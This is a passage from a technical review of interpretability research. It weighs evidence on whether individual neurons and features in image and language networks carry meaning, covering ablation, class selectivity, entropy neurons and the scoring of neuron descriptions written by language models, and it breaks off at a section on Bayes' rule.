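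Other recent work suggests the same. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Tigges and colleagues (2026) that a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also computes with small sets of neurons, and that short descriptions can predict when those neurons respond strongly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates what an MLP block computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

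These findings concern how few neurons a task needs, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The other 234 also had high influence scores. The findings do suggest that a low alignment score is less surprising for one number in a compressed output than for a neuron that passes through its own nonlinear function, because nothing pushes features in the compressed output to line up with the axes.

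### Freiesleben's case against concepts in single units

Freiesleben argues that networks probably don't represent human concepts in individual units. To represent a concept, he says, a unit must be active when the concept appears (*coactivation*) and play the concept's role in the prediction (*functional role*), and he finds the evidence for both weak. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues displayed had an IoU of at most about 0.3, and the cut-off of 0.04 is much lower. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing a single unit usually has only a modest effect on the network's performance.

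The low IoU scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 1.7%, also scores about 0.3, because it misses about 70% of the concept's pixels. Those missed pixels still matter for coactivation, and Fong and Vedaldi's results support Freiesleben on this point. For concepts such as dogs and trains, even the best single unit had an IoU of 0 on many images that contained the concept, often because it never reached its threshold.

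The 37 airplane units count against the idea that any one of them represents airplanes by itself, but they don't show that any of them is irrelevant to airplanes. If several units carry similar information, removing one may change little because the others remain. The 64-unit layer has no duplicate units, yet switching one off still removes only 1/64 of each feature's variance. Together, the 64 units hold all the layer's information.

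Freiesleben's conclusion therefore fits the evidence on distributed representations, but it concerns where concepts are stored. It does not imply that the units are meaningless, and he does not claim this. He thinks networks probably learn both human concepts and concepts that people do not use. Part of his evidence for the human concepts comes from a method that finds a direction in a whole layer by separating images with a concept from images without it. Moving activations along such directions showed, for example, that an image classifier relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines.

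His two conditions can also apply to directions, since he allows a part of a model to be a combination of other parts. In the 64-unit layer, a feature's direction is active exactly when the feature is present, and removing that direction deletes the feature without changing the other 63. If later layers use the feature, its direction meets both conditions, although no single unit comes close to meeting either.

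## Units whose role shows in their effect on the output

An alignment score depends only on which inputs make a unit fire, so it can't show whether the unit helps produce the output. Ablation tests this directly, but the result depends on what value researchers fix the unit at. If a unit always outputs 5, setting it to its mean changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes an offset that later layers may need. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the unit's variation matters, and zero ablation tests whether the network needs the unit at all.

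Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that in networks trained to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10, replacing a unit's activation with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero, and they used zeros from then on. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that zeros did slightly more damage in a few of their networks. Setting a unit to a value it rarely takes can also disrupt a network by itself, so even a large effect needs careful interpretation.

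### Selectivity for classes

Several ablation studies of image classifiers compared a unit's importance with its *class selectivity*, which measures how much more strongly the unit responds to one class than to the rest:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

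With ten equally common classes, a unit that outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine has an index of 1. A unit that outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has a $\mu_{-max}$ of 4/9 and an index of 5/13, or about 0.38. But the second unit gives more information about the class, 1 bit compared with 0.47. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the index. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures this quantity, and got similar results.

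Class selectivity also differs from alignment with a concept. A perfect wheel detector matches the concept "wheel" but is only moderately selective, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. A unit that recognises a single class by a texture nobody has named is highly selective but may match no concept in the annotation set.

A unit can even have a selectivity of 0 and still be indispensable. Amjad and colleagues describe two units that each output 0 or 1, in a network where the class depends only on whether the two outputs differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half the images of either class, so neither carries any information about the class by itself, but together they determine it exactly. Setting either unit to 0 would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing.

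### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers and compared the resulting damage with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, selective units again mattered no more than others. The researchers concluded that research focused on highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had not measured selectivity for features other than classes. Their result is therefore not direct evidence about alignment scores, but it does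 show that units without a favourite class can matter as much as selective ones.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* accepts this result for overall accuracy but shows that the average can hide large losses in individual classes. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 200 test images per class, these two classes lost about 76 correct answers, roughly half of the net loss over all 73,000 images.

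Other units in the network behaved similarly. Removing any one of them lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the conv5 units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes, the worst-affected one will always show some drop by chance, so the researchers also removed random directions from the layer as a baseline. Removing units hurt the worst-affected class more than removing random directions did.

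The same study compared this damage with each unit's best IoU. Units with a lower IoU tended to cause larger drops in overall accuracy, while those with a higher IoU tended to cause larger drops in a single class. In this AlexNet, a low alignment score was therefore a sign of somewhat broader importance. Bau and colleagues later found the opposite tendency in VGG-16, but they counted the classes for which a unit was important instead of measuring the total accuracy lost. The networks also differed, so generalising from either result would be unwise.

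Alignment scores that network dissection discards may also help predict a unit's role. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which scene class removing a unit would harm most, using the unit's IoU with every concept rather than only the highest. On networks it had not seen, the classifier picked the correct class out of 365 for 38.67% of units.

The researchers trained another AlexNet with dropout on conv5. Dropout switches off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. With dropout, far fewer units matched a concept, and removing any one unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. The network's accuracy was only 2% lower. Most of its conv5 units would look uninterpretable and unimportant if judged one at a time, even though the layer as a whole still worked.

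### Comparing units within a layer

Part of the dispute over selectivity may come from comparing units in different layers. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units the more selective ones appear to matter less, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*.

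Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in small, fully connected networks. They ranked the units by mutual information or by a selectivity measure related to the one above, then removed increasing numbers of units from the top or bottom of the ranking. Across a whole network, the rankings poorly predicted the units' importance. Within single layers, however, removing the highest-ranked units generally did more damage than removing random ones.

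This explanation only partly resolves the conflict. Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation mainly in early layers when they calculated it separately for each layer, so mixing layers cannot have produced all of it. Their network also used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks trained with it.

### Training with selectivity penalised or rewarded

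Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean class selectivity of the network's units, excluding the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The table shows the effect of penalising selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

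| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 20 with only a 2% loss in accuracy.

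The network might have moved its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty did not apply. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. These became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply shifted its selectivity from units to combinations.

Hardly any unit in the most heavily penalised networks strongly preferred one class, but the networks still classified images well, so their accuracy must have depended mostly on unselective units. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity only for classes, so these units could still have matched concepts that several classes share, such as wheels or fur.

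A unit's importance can also change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start reduced the network's final accuracy, but penalising it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the finished network, removing selective units from these layers did less damage than removing random ones, although the reverse was true in the last group of layers. Ranadive and colleagues call the remaining selective units in the early and middle layers vestigial. A clear preference for one class can therefore be left over from earlier in training, while units without one contribute more to the finished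 network.

### Accuracy on the inputs that activate a unit

Mu and Andreas studied how interpretability relates to performance without ablating anything. For each neuron, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs where the neuron fired and compared this with the neuron's IoU. In their scene classifier, the correlation was 0.31, so the model tended to be more accurate when better-explained neurons were active. In their natural language inference network, which decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the correlation was −0.60.

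The difference probably comes from the concepts available in each search. The image concepts were objects, parts and scenes, which help in recognising a place. The sentence concepts were individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. No short formula built from these can capture whether one sentence follows from another. If a formula describes a neuron well, the neuron probably relies on a shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. The shortcut works on many examples in the dataset but fails on others.

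In the language network, a low score was therefore a mildly good sign. Some low-scoring neurons may take part in reasoning that the list cannot describe, although others may just be noisy. The correlations do not establish what any neuron contributes, because a neuron that fires on easy inputs could do well on this measure even if no later layer used its output.

### Why removing an important unit may change nothing

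An ablation that doesn't change the output is also weak evidence that a unit has no role, most obviously when another unit can replace it. Suppose a network reports a dog whenever the outputs of two units add up to more than 0.5, and each unit outputs 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit leaves a total of 1 for dogs, so the network still reports them. Removing both makes it miss every dog. Researchers who ablated only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had a role.

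*Cumulative ablation*, which removes units one after another without restoring any, can reveal such redundancy. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. Amjad and colleagues found even more redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They had to remove about 250 of the layer's 500 units before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

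Researchers can also reverse the test by keeping a small group of units and holding all others fixed, as Arora and colleagues did. This shows whether the group is sufficient for a task, but the remaining units may still have a role, since they may contain copies of the same information.

Gains can also cancel losses in an average over classes. Leavitt and Morcos note that removing a unit may improve the results for some classes while harming others. The average can also hide a large loss in one class, as it did for the bed unit.

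Some units may matter only on rare inputs, which a test set can miss. If a unit affects one input in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a random test set of 10,000 inputs contains none that it affects. A larger test set would help. So would a test set chosen to include those inputs, but choosing them requires some idea of what the unit does.

### A neuron that lowers a language model's confidence

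Some neurons in language models affect the output in ways that are easier to describe than the text that activates them. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by calculating a score, called a *logit*, for every possible token and converting the logits into probabilities. The *entropy* of these probabilities is high when many tokens share the probability and low when one token has most of it.

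In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons* in the final layer, which have large outgoing weights but little direct effect on the logits. Training penalised large weights, so it would probably have shrunk their outgoing weights if the neurons had no use.

The explanation involves the last steps of the model's calculation. The model keeps its working state in a vector $x$. In simplified form, it divides this vector by a measure of its spread, $s$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to obtain the logits:

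$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U\,x}{s}$$

An entropy neuron adds a vector $v$ for which $W_U v$ is almost zero, so the numerator hardly changes. But adding $v$ increases the spread from $s$ to a larger value $s'$, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor, $s/s'$. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. In GPT-2 Small, an older language model, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the state have almost no direct effect on the logits, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to these.

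Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by fixing each neuron's activation at its mean, first with $s$ free to change and then with $s$ held constant. Holding $s$ constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of fixing six entropy neurons.

One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, can look patternless when judged by the text that activates it. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of ordinary web text, each 100 tokens long, and repeated each passage immediately after itself. The neuron became more active during the repetition, whatever the passage was about. When the researchers disabled three components that detect repeated text, the neuron's activity fell close to its level in the first copy. The neuron therefore responds to repetition, so a search over words, parts of speech and topics would probably find no good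 match.

The neuron's effect on the output is much easier to see. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its mean over the first copy of the repeated text, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus keeps the model from becoming too confident that a repetition will continue. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

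Averaging a neuron's effects on the loss could easily hide this role. Suppose a neuron adds 0.01 to the loss on 99 tokens and subtracts 1 on the hundredth. On average, it reduces the loss by only 0.0001 per token. Stolfo and colleagues instead averaged the absolute size of the changes, which would give about 0.02 in this example.

Researchers have found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also identified *token frequency neurons*, which move the model's predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency. This effect is spread over the entire vocabulary, so no single word or topic would describe it.

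### Describing a unit by what it promotes

Automated descriptions of a neuron or feature usually rely on the texts that activate it most. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) added two methods that use the feature's effect on the model's output. *VocabProj* applies the model's output matrix to the feature's vector and lists the tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses. *TokenChange* sets the feature to a high value on 32 short texts and lists the tokens whose logits change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

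In one of their examples, the texts that activate a feature are mostly about business and competition, but amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Together, these two observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a description that neither would lead someone to alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a feature's description matched its effect on the output. They amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and had another language model pick the text that fitted the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions based on activating texts succeeded 49.2% of the time and VocabProj descriptions 56.5%. Activating texts were the better source in a separate test, which checked whether sentences written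 to fit a description activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj descriptions.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a broader version of the input description. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation. So even a correct description of what activates a feature can leave out much of what the feature does.

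Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features that had never activated on the dataset used to describe them. For each feature, they created 1,600 prompts from its VocabProj and TokenChange results. At least one of these prompts worked for 62% of the features from the model's main working state and 9.1% of those from its MLP blocks. These features were not dead, and the original dataset had lacked inputs that activate them. But most of the successes came from a single token placed after a start-of-text marker. With 1,600 attempts per feature, such a success only weakly supports the description used to create the prompt.

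Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that methods that describe effects with lists of tokens may fail on features that words do not describe naturally, such as those that track a token's position in the text. These methods would probably also fail on the entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small. VocabProj would still list the 50 tokens the neuron promotes most, but the neuron has almost no direct effect on any of them, and the list would not show that the neuron lowers the model's confidence.

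## Low scores for explanations written by language models

Many researchers no longer search a fixed list of concepts. They have a language model write a description of each unit, so a missing label can't rule out the right answer. The *explanation score* measures how well such a description predicts the unit's activity. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and save the excerpts that activate the unit most.
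2. Show some of these excerpts, with the unit's activity marked, to a language model called the *explainer*, which writes a short description.
3. Choose new excerpts for the test, usually a mix of strongly activating ones and random ones.
4. Give the description and the new excerpts to a second model, the *simulator*, which predicts the unit's activation on each token, often on a scale from 0 to 10.
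5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

The research group EleutherAI describes a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text is "Don't stop now. They won't stop at this stop", and each word is one token. The table shows the unit's activations and the predictions from two imperfect descriptions.

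| | Don't | stop | now | They | won't | stop | at | this | stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "The word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.76 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The overly broad description would have scored 1 if the text had ended after "won't stop", because nothing in the text would have exposed the mistake. EleutherAI criticises the method for this reason. The top excerpts mainly test whether a description covers what activates the unit, and random excerpts rarely contain near misses such as "this stop".

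### The neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, with GPT-4 writing and scoring the explanations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to 0.

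Discussions of the study also mention 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total) with explanations that capture more than half the variance in activation. OpenAI's summary doesn't include this figure, but it is plausible. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so half the variance corresponds to a score of about 0.71, and more neurons should pass 0.71 than 0.8. By the same conversion, a score of 0.151 corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

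OpenAI did not conclude that the low-scoring neurons were meaningless. It reported finding many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain well, and said that most of the well-explained ones were not very interesting. It suggested that some neurons may be too complex for a short description, because they respond to many concepts or to one that people have no word for.

Other people make the stronger claim that some neurons have no meaningful pattern in their activations. The GPT-2 scores don't support this claim of *no regular response*. A score near 0 shows only that one description, which one model wrote after seeing a few excerpts, failed to predict a neuron's activity. Better evidence would be that people who had studied many examples still couldn't predict the activity, even when they didn't have to sum up the pattern in a sentence.

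High scores are also less reliable than they look. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2's neurons activate on all the texts that fit their explanations and on no others. Even the highest-scoring 0.6% of explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, where a perfect explanation would get 1 for both. The study also found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles the explanations implied.

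### Where a low score can come from

Liu and colleagues define the target explanation $E^*$ for a set of activations $D$ as the one that would score highest among all possible descriptions. A study can score only the few descriptions that its explainer happens to write, and for each of these

$$\mathrm{Score}(E, D) \le \mathrm{Score}(E^*, D)$$

A low score on the left doesn't limit how high the score on the right could be. The left score may be low because of the unit, the excerpts, the explainer, the simulator or the metric. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and holding the others fixed.

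| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Excerpts | Show the explainer excerpts from the whole range of activations, or from another collection of text |
| Explainer | Have a stronger model or a person describe the unit from the same excerpts |
| Simulator | Have another model or a person make predictions from the same description |
| Metric | Score the same description with another measure or on other test inputs |
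| Unit | Leave out the description and test whether people can recognise new inputs that activate the unit |

An explainer can fail by chance. Choi and colleagues had a model describe one neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct five times. The excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly were in English, Russian and Italian, and included "NOTABUG" and "stabilito". One description, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The other four scored 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The lowest-scoring description was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". A researcher who had asked for only one description would probably have classed this neuron as unexplained.

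Choi and colleagues changed the selection of excerpts and the worked example in the prompt for each attempt to get varied descriptions. The average score of the best description rose quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 attempts accurately predicted the averages for up to 50. The curve levels off at a limit, which rose when the researchers fine-tuned the explainer on its own best descriptions. At least part of the limit therefore came from the explainer rather than the neurons.

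Even the format of the excerpts affected the scores. Highlighting the most active words gave better descriptions than OpenAI's method of listing a number beside every token. OpenAI had raised scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable explainers also scored higher on average, though people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. None of these changes altered the neurons. OpenAI also got higher scores by changing the neurons themselves, training networks with different activation functions, so the explainer was not the only cause of low scores.

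A newer model may describe the same neuron very differently. The website Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to names of people or places, and GPT-5 as responding to a particular basketball player and to repeated numerals or patterns of characters. The site gives no score for either description, so the newer one is not necessarily better.

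The choice of simulator can affect a score as much as the choice of explainer. For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues compared automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, who could revise each of their own after seeing its score. They then scored all the descriptions with two simulators.

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
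| Larger model with a prompt and no fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The neurons and descriptions were the same in both rows. The higher scores are not necessarily closer to the truth, since fine-tuning may teach a simulator links between descriptions and activations that no person would make. Choi and colleagues also found a clear simulator failure. Some neurons respond to the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, and when a description contained one of these markers, the simulator at first treated it as a real marker instead of as text. It could not score these descriptions until the researchers replaced the markers with substitutes.

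The neurons that were hard for the automatic explainer tended to be hard for the human expert too, which is some evidence that some neurons are inherently harder to explain. But the expert and the explainer worked from the same top excerpts, so both could have missed the same patterns. Choi and colleagues note that neurons that strongly influence the model's behaviour sometimes have activations below the range these excerpts cover.

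### Testing descriptions with generated images

Scoring a description mainly on top excerpts doesn't show how well it fits the rest of a unit's activity. One way to avoid this problem is to create new inputs that fit the description. *CoSy* does this for image networks. It uses an image generator to make pictures from the description, then uses AUC to compare the unit's average activation on each picture with its activations on ordinary control photographs.

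The researchers first tried this on output neurons, whose correct description is the name of a class. Correct descriptions averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, and random ones averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then described 50 randomly chosen neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. *CLIP-Dissect* and INVERT chose from lists of concepts, while a third method, MILAN, used a small trained network to write descriptions of the most activating images.

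| Network and training data | MILAN | *CLIP-Dissect* | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

A researcher who used only MILAN on ResNet50 would have found descriptions no better than guesses and might have blamed the neurons. Other methods produced simple descriptions of neurons in that layer that scored very well, though INVERT has an advantage because it also chooses its descriptions by AUC. MILAN often wrote vague phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so part of its low score may come from the generator. For the same reason, a low *CoSy* score is weak evidence against a description of an abstract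 pattern. All the methods did worse in the early layers of ResNet18, where such patterns are common.

### Asking people about all of a unit's activity

Human raters usually see only the images that activate a unit most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the described concept over all the images in a dataset. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and description, and rater errors would have made the results for rare concepts unreliable.

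To see why, suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a concept. The raters in the study were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, they would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 images and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A neuron that fired on exactly the right 50 images would have a correlation of only 0.07 with the raters' labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues used an image-and-text model called SigLIP to estimate which images showed the concept. They mainly showed raters the images likely to affect the correlation most, and corrected for this uneven selection in the calculation. They combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, so that a single "yes" on an unlikely image did not count as proof. Rating all 1,000 pairs in the study, with two raters and 90 images per pair, cost $720.

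The comparison covered five methods and 100 random neurons in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B-16. Two of the methods, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, are based on large language models. Describe-and-Dissect writes its descriptions from the images that most activate a neuron. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, MAIA proposes inputs, examines the activations and then plans further experiments. The table shows correlations averaged over both networks and over two ways of combining the ratings.

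| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.19 |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

The methods based on large language models did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because descriptions based on the top images are too specific to fit weaker activations, and because the quality of the language models' descriptions varied more from neuron to neuron. The winning method chose each description from a fixed list, but fitted its choice to the entire range of activations. The scores are also rough estimates. *Beyond Top Activations*, the revised study, reports an expected error of 20% to 25% in a typical correlation, even with the planned three raters and 180 images per neuron.

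In a preliminary comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the human raters with SigLIP. Network dissection's labels averaged 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the ViT-B-16, while Linear Explanations with one concept averaged 0.24 and 0.30. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) had already reported that its descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. The SigLIP comparison favours Linear Explanations because the winning version also used SigLIP to find its descriptions, and because network dissection was not designed for the single activations of the ViT-B-16. But Linear Explanations also came first with human raters, so the use of SigLIP does not fully explain its lead.

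### An AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.15

On the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on objects, *CLIP-Dissect* had an average AUC of 0.95 in the *CoSy* study and a correlation of 0.15 to 0.18 in the crowdsourced study. The two studies sampled different neurons at random, but the choice of measure can explain most of the gap.

In the *CoSy* study, images generated from *CLIP-Dissect*'s descriptions activated the ResNet50 neurons about five standard deviations more than the control photographs did. Suppose the concept appears in a fraction $p = 0.001$ of ordinary images and raises activation by $d = 5$ standard deviations, with the same spread of activations in both groups. The correlation is then

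$$\frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2\,p(1-p)}} \approx 0.16$$

If activations also follow a bell curve in each group, the AUC is above 0.999. An image containing the concept almost always activates the unit more strongly than a random image does, but the concept accounts for only about 2% of the variance, because the unit's activity also varies over the other 99.9% of images. The concept would therefore seem to be a good explanation of what activates the unit strongly, even though it hardly helps predict the unit's activity across all images.

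Some newer scores for language models also test weaker activations. For example, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* takes excerpts from all levels of activation, highlights some of the words, and asks a model whether those words should activate the feature.

### Finding the odd one out

The most direct test of the unit itself doesn't use a description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words. The task in their test is to pick, from five short excerpts, the one that doesn't activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

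Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.83) but were usually somewhat lower than the human scores.

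The features that scored below 30% are more likely to have no regular response than neurons with a poor written description. Some may still have scored low by chance, because people saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts per feature on average. With ten sets, a feature whose true accuracy was 40% would score below 30% about one time in six. A regular pattern can also be too long to fit in an excerpt, since each had only 32 tokens. The entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small became more active when a passage of 100 tokens repeated, and no excerpt could show both copies.

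A good score for a feature doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had explanation scores similar to those of features from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). A random network is still a fixed function of its input, so its features can respond consistently to particular words. High scores are therefore better evidence that a feature responds consistently than that the network learned it.

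### How many units remain undescribed

Descriptions have probably improved since OpenAI's GPT-2 study, but the published results don't show how far the share of neurons without a good description has fallen. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The most common scores in each layer were close to 0.5 or higher, whereas in OpenAI's study they were mostly close to 0. However, Choi and colleagues studied a different network with different text, used a fine-tuned simulator, and kept the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron.

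The fairest comparison uses their simulator without fine-tuning, prompted in the same way as OpenAI's. The average score for 100 neurons was then 0.38, still more than twice OpenAI's 0.151. We would need a common cut-off to turn these averages into a share of undescribed units, and the same network to compare fairly over time. The improvement is also uneven. In several of Llama's middle layers and in its last two, the scores form two separate clusters, so many neurons there still have much worse descriptions than the rest. The explainer was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might move some of those neurons into the higher cluster.

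## How much a failed search proves, and what would prove more

A low alignment score, whichever method produced it, means that a search for a description that fits the neuron did not find one. How much this proves depends on how often the same search succeeds on neurons that do have such a description. If it misses most of them, a low score is weak evidence that a neuron is meaningless.

Medical statisticians have warned for decades against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, consider this misreading a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important. Alderson (2004), in an editorial with the same title, recalls that they objected to calling such studies "negative", because a study may have been too small to exclude an important difference. Altman and Bland (2004), in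 *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, give the example of a trial in which researchers declared removing the adenoids ineffective. The 95% confidence interval for further ear infections still included an absolute reduction of 18%, not far short of the 25% the trial was designed to detect.

### Bayes' rule for a failed search

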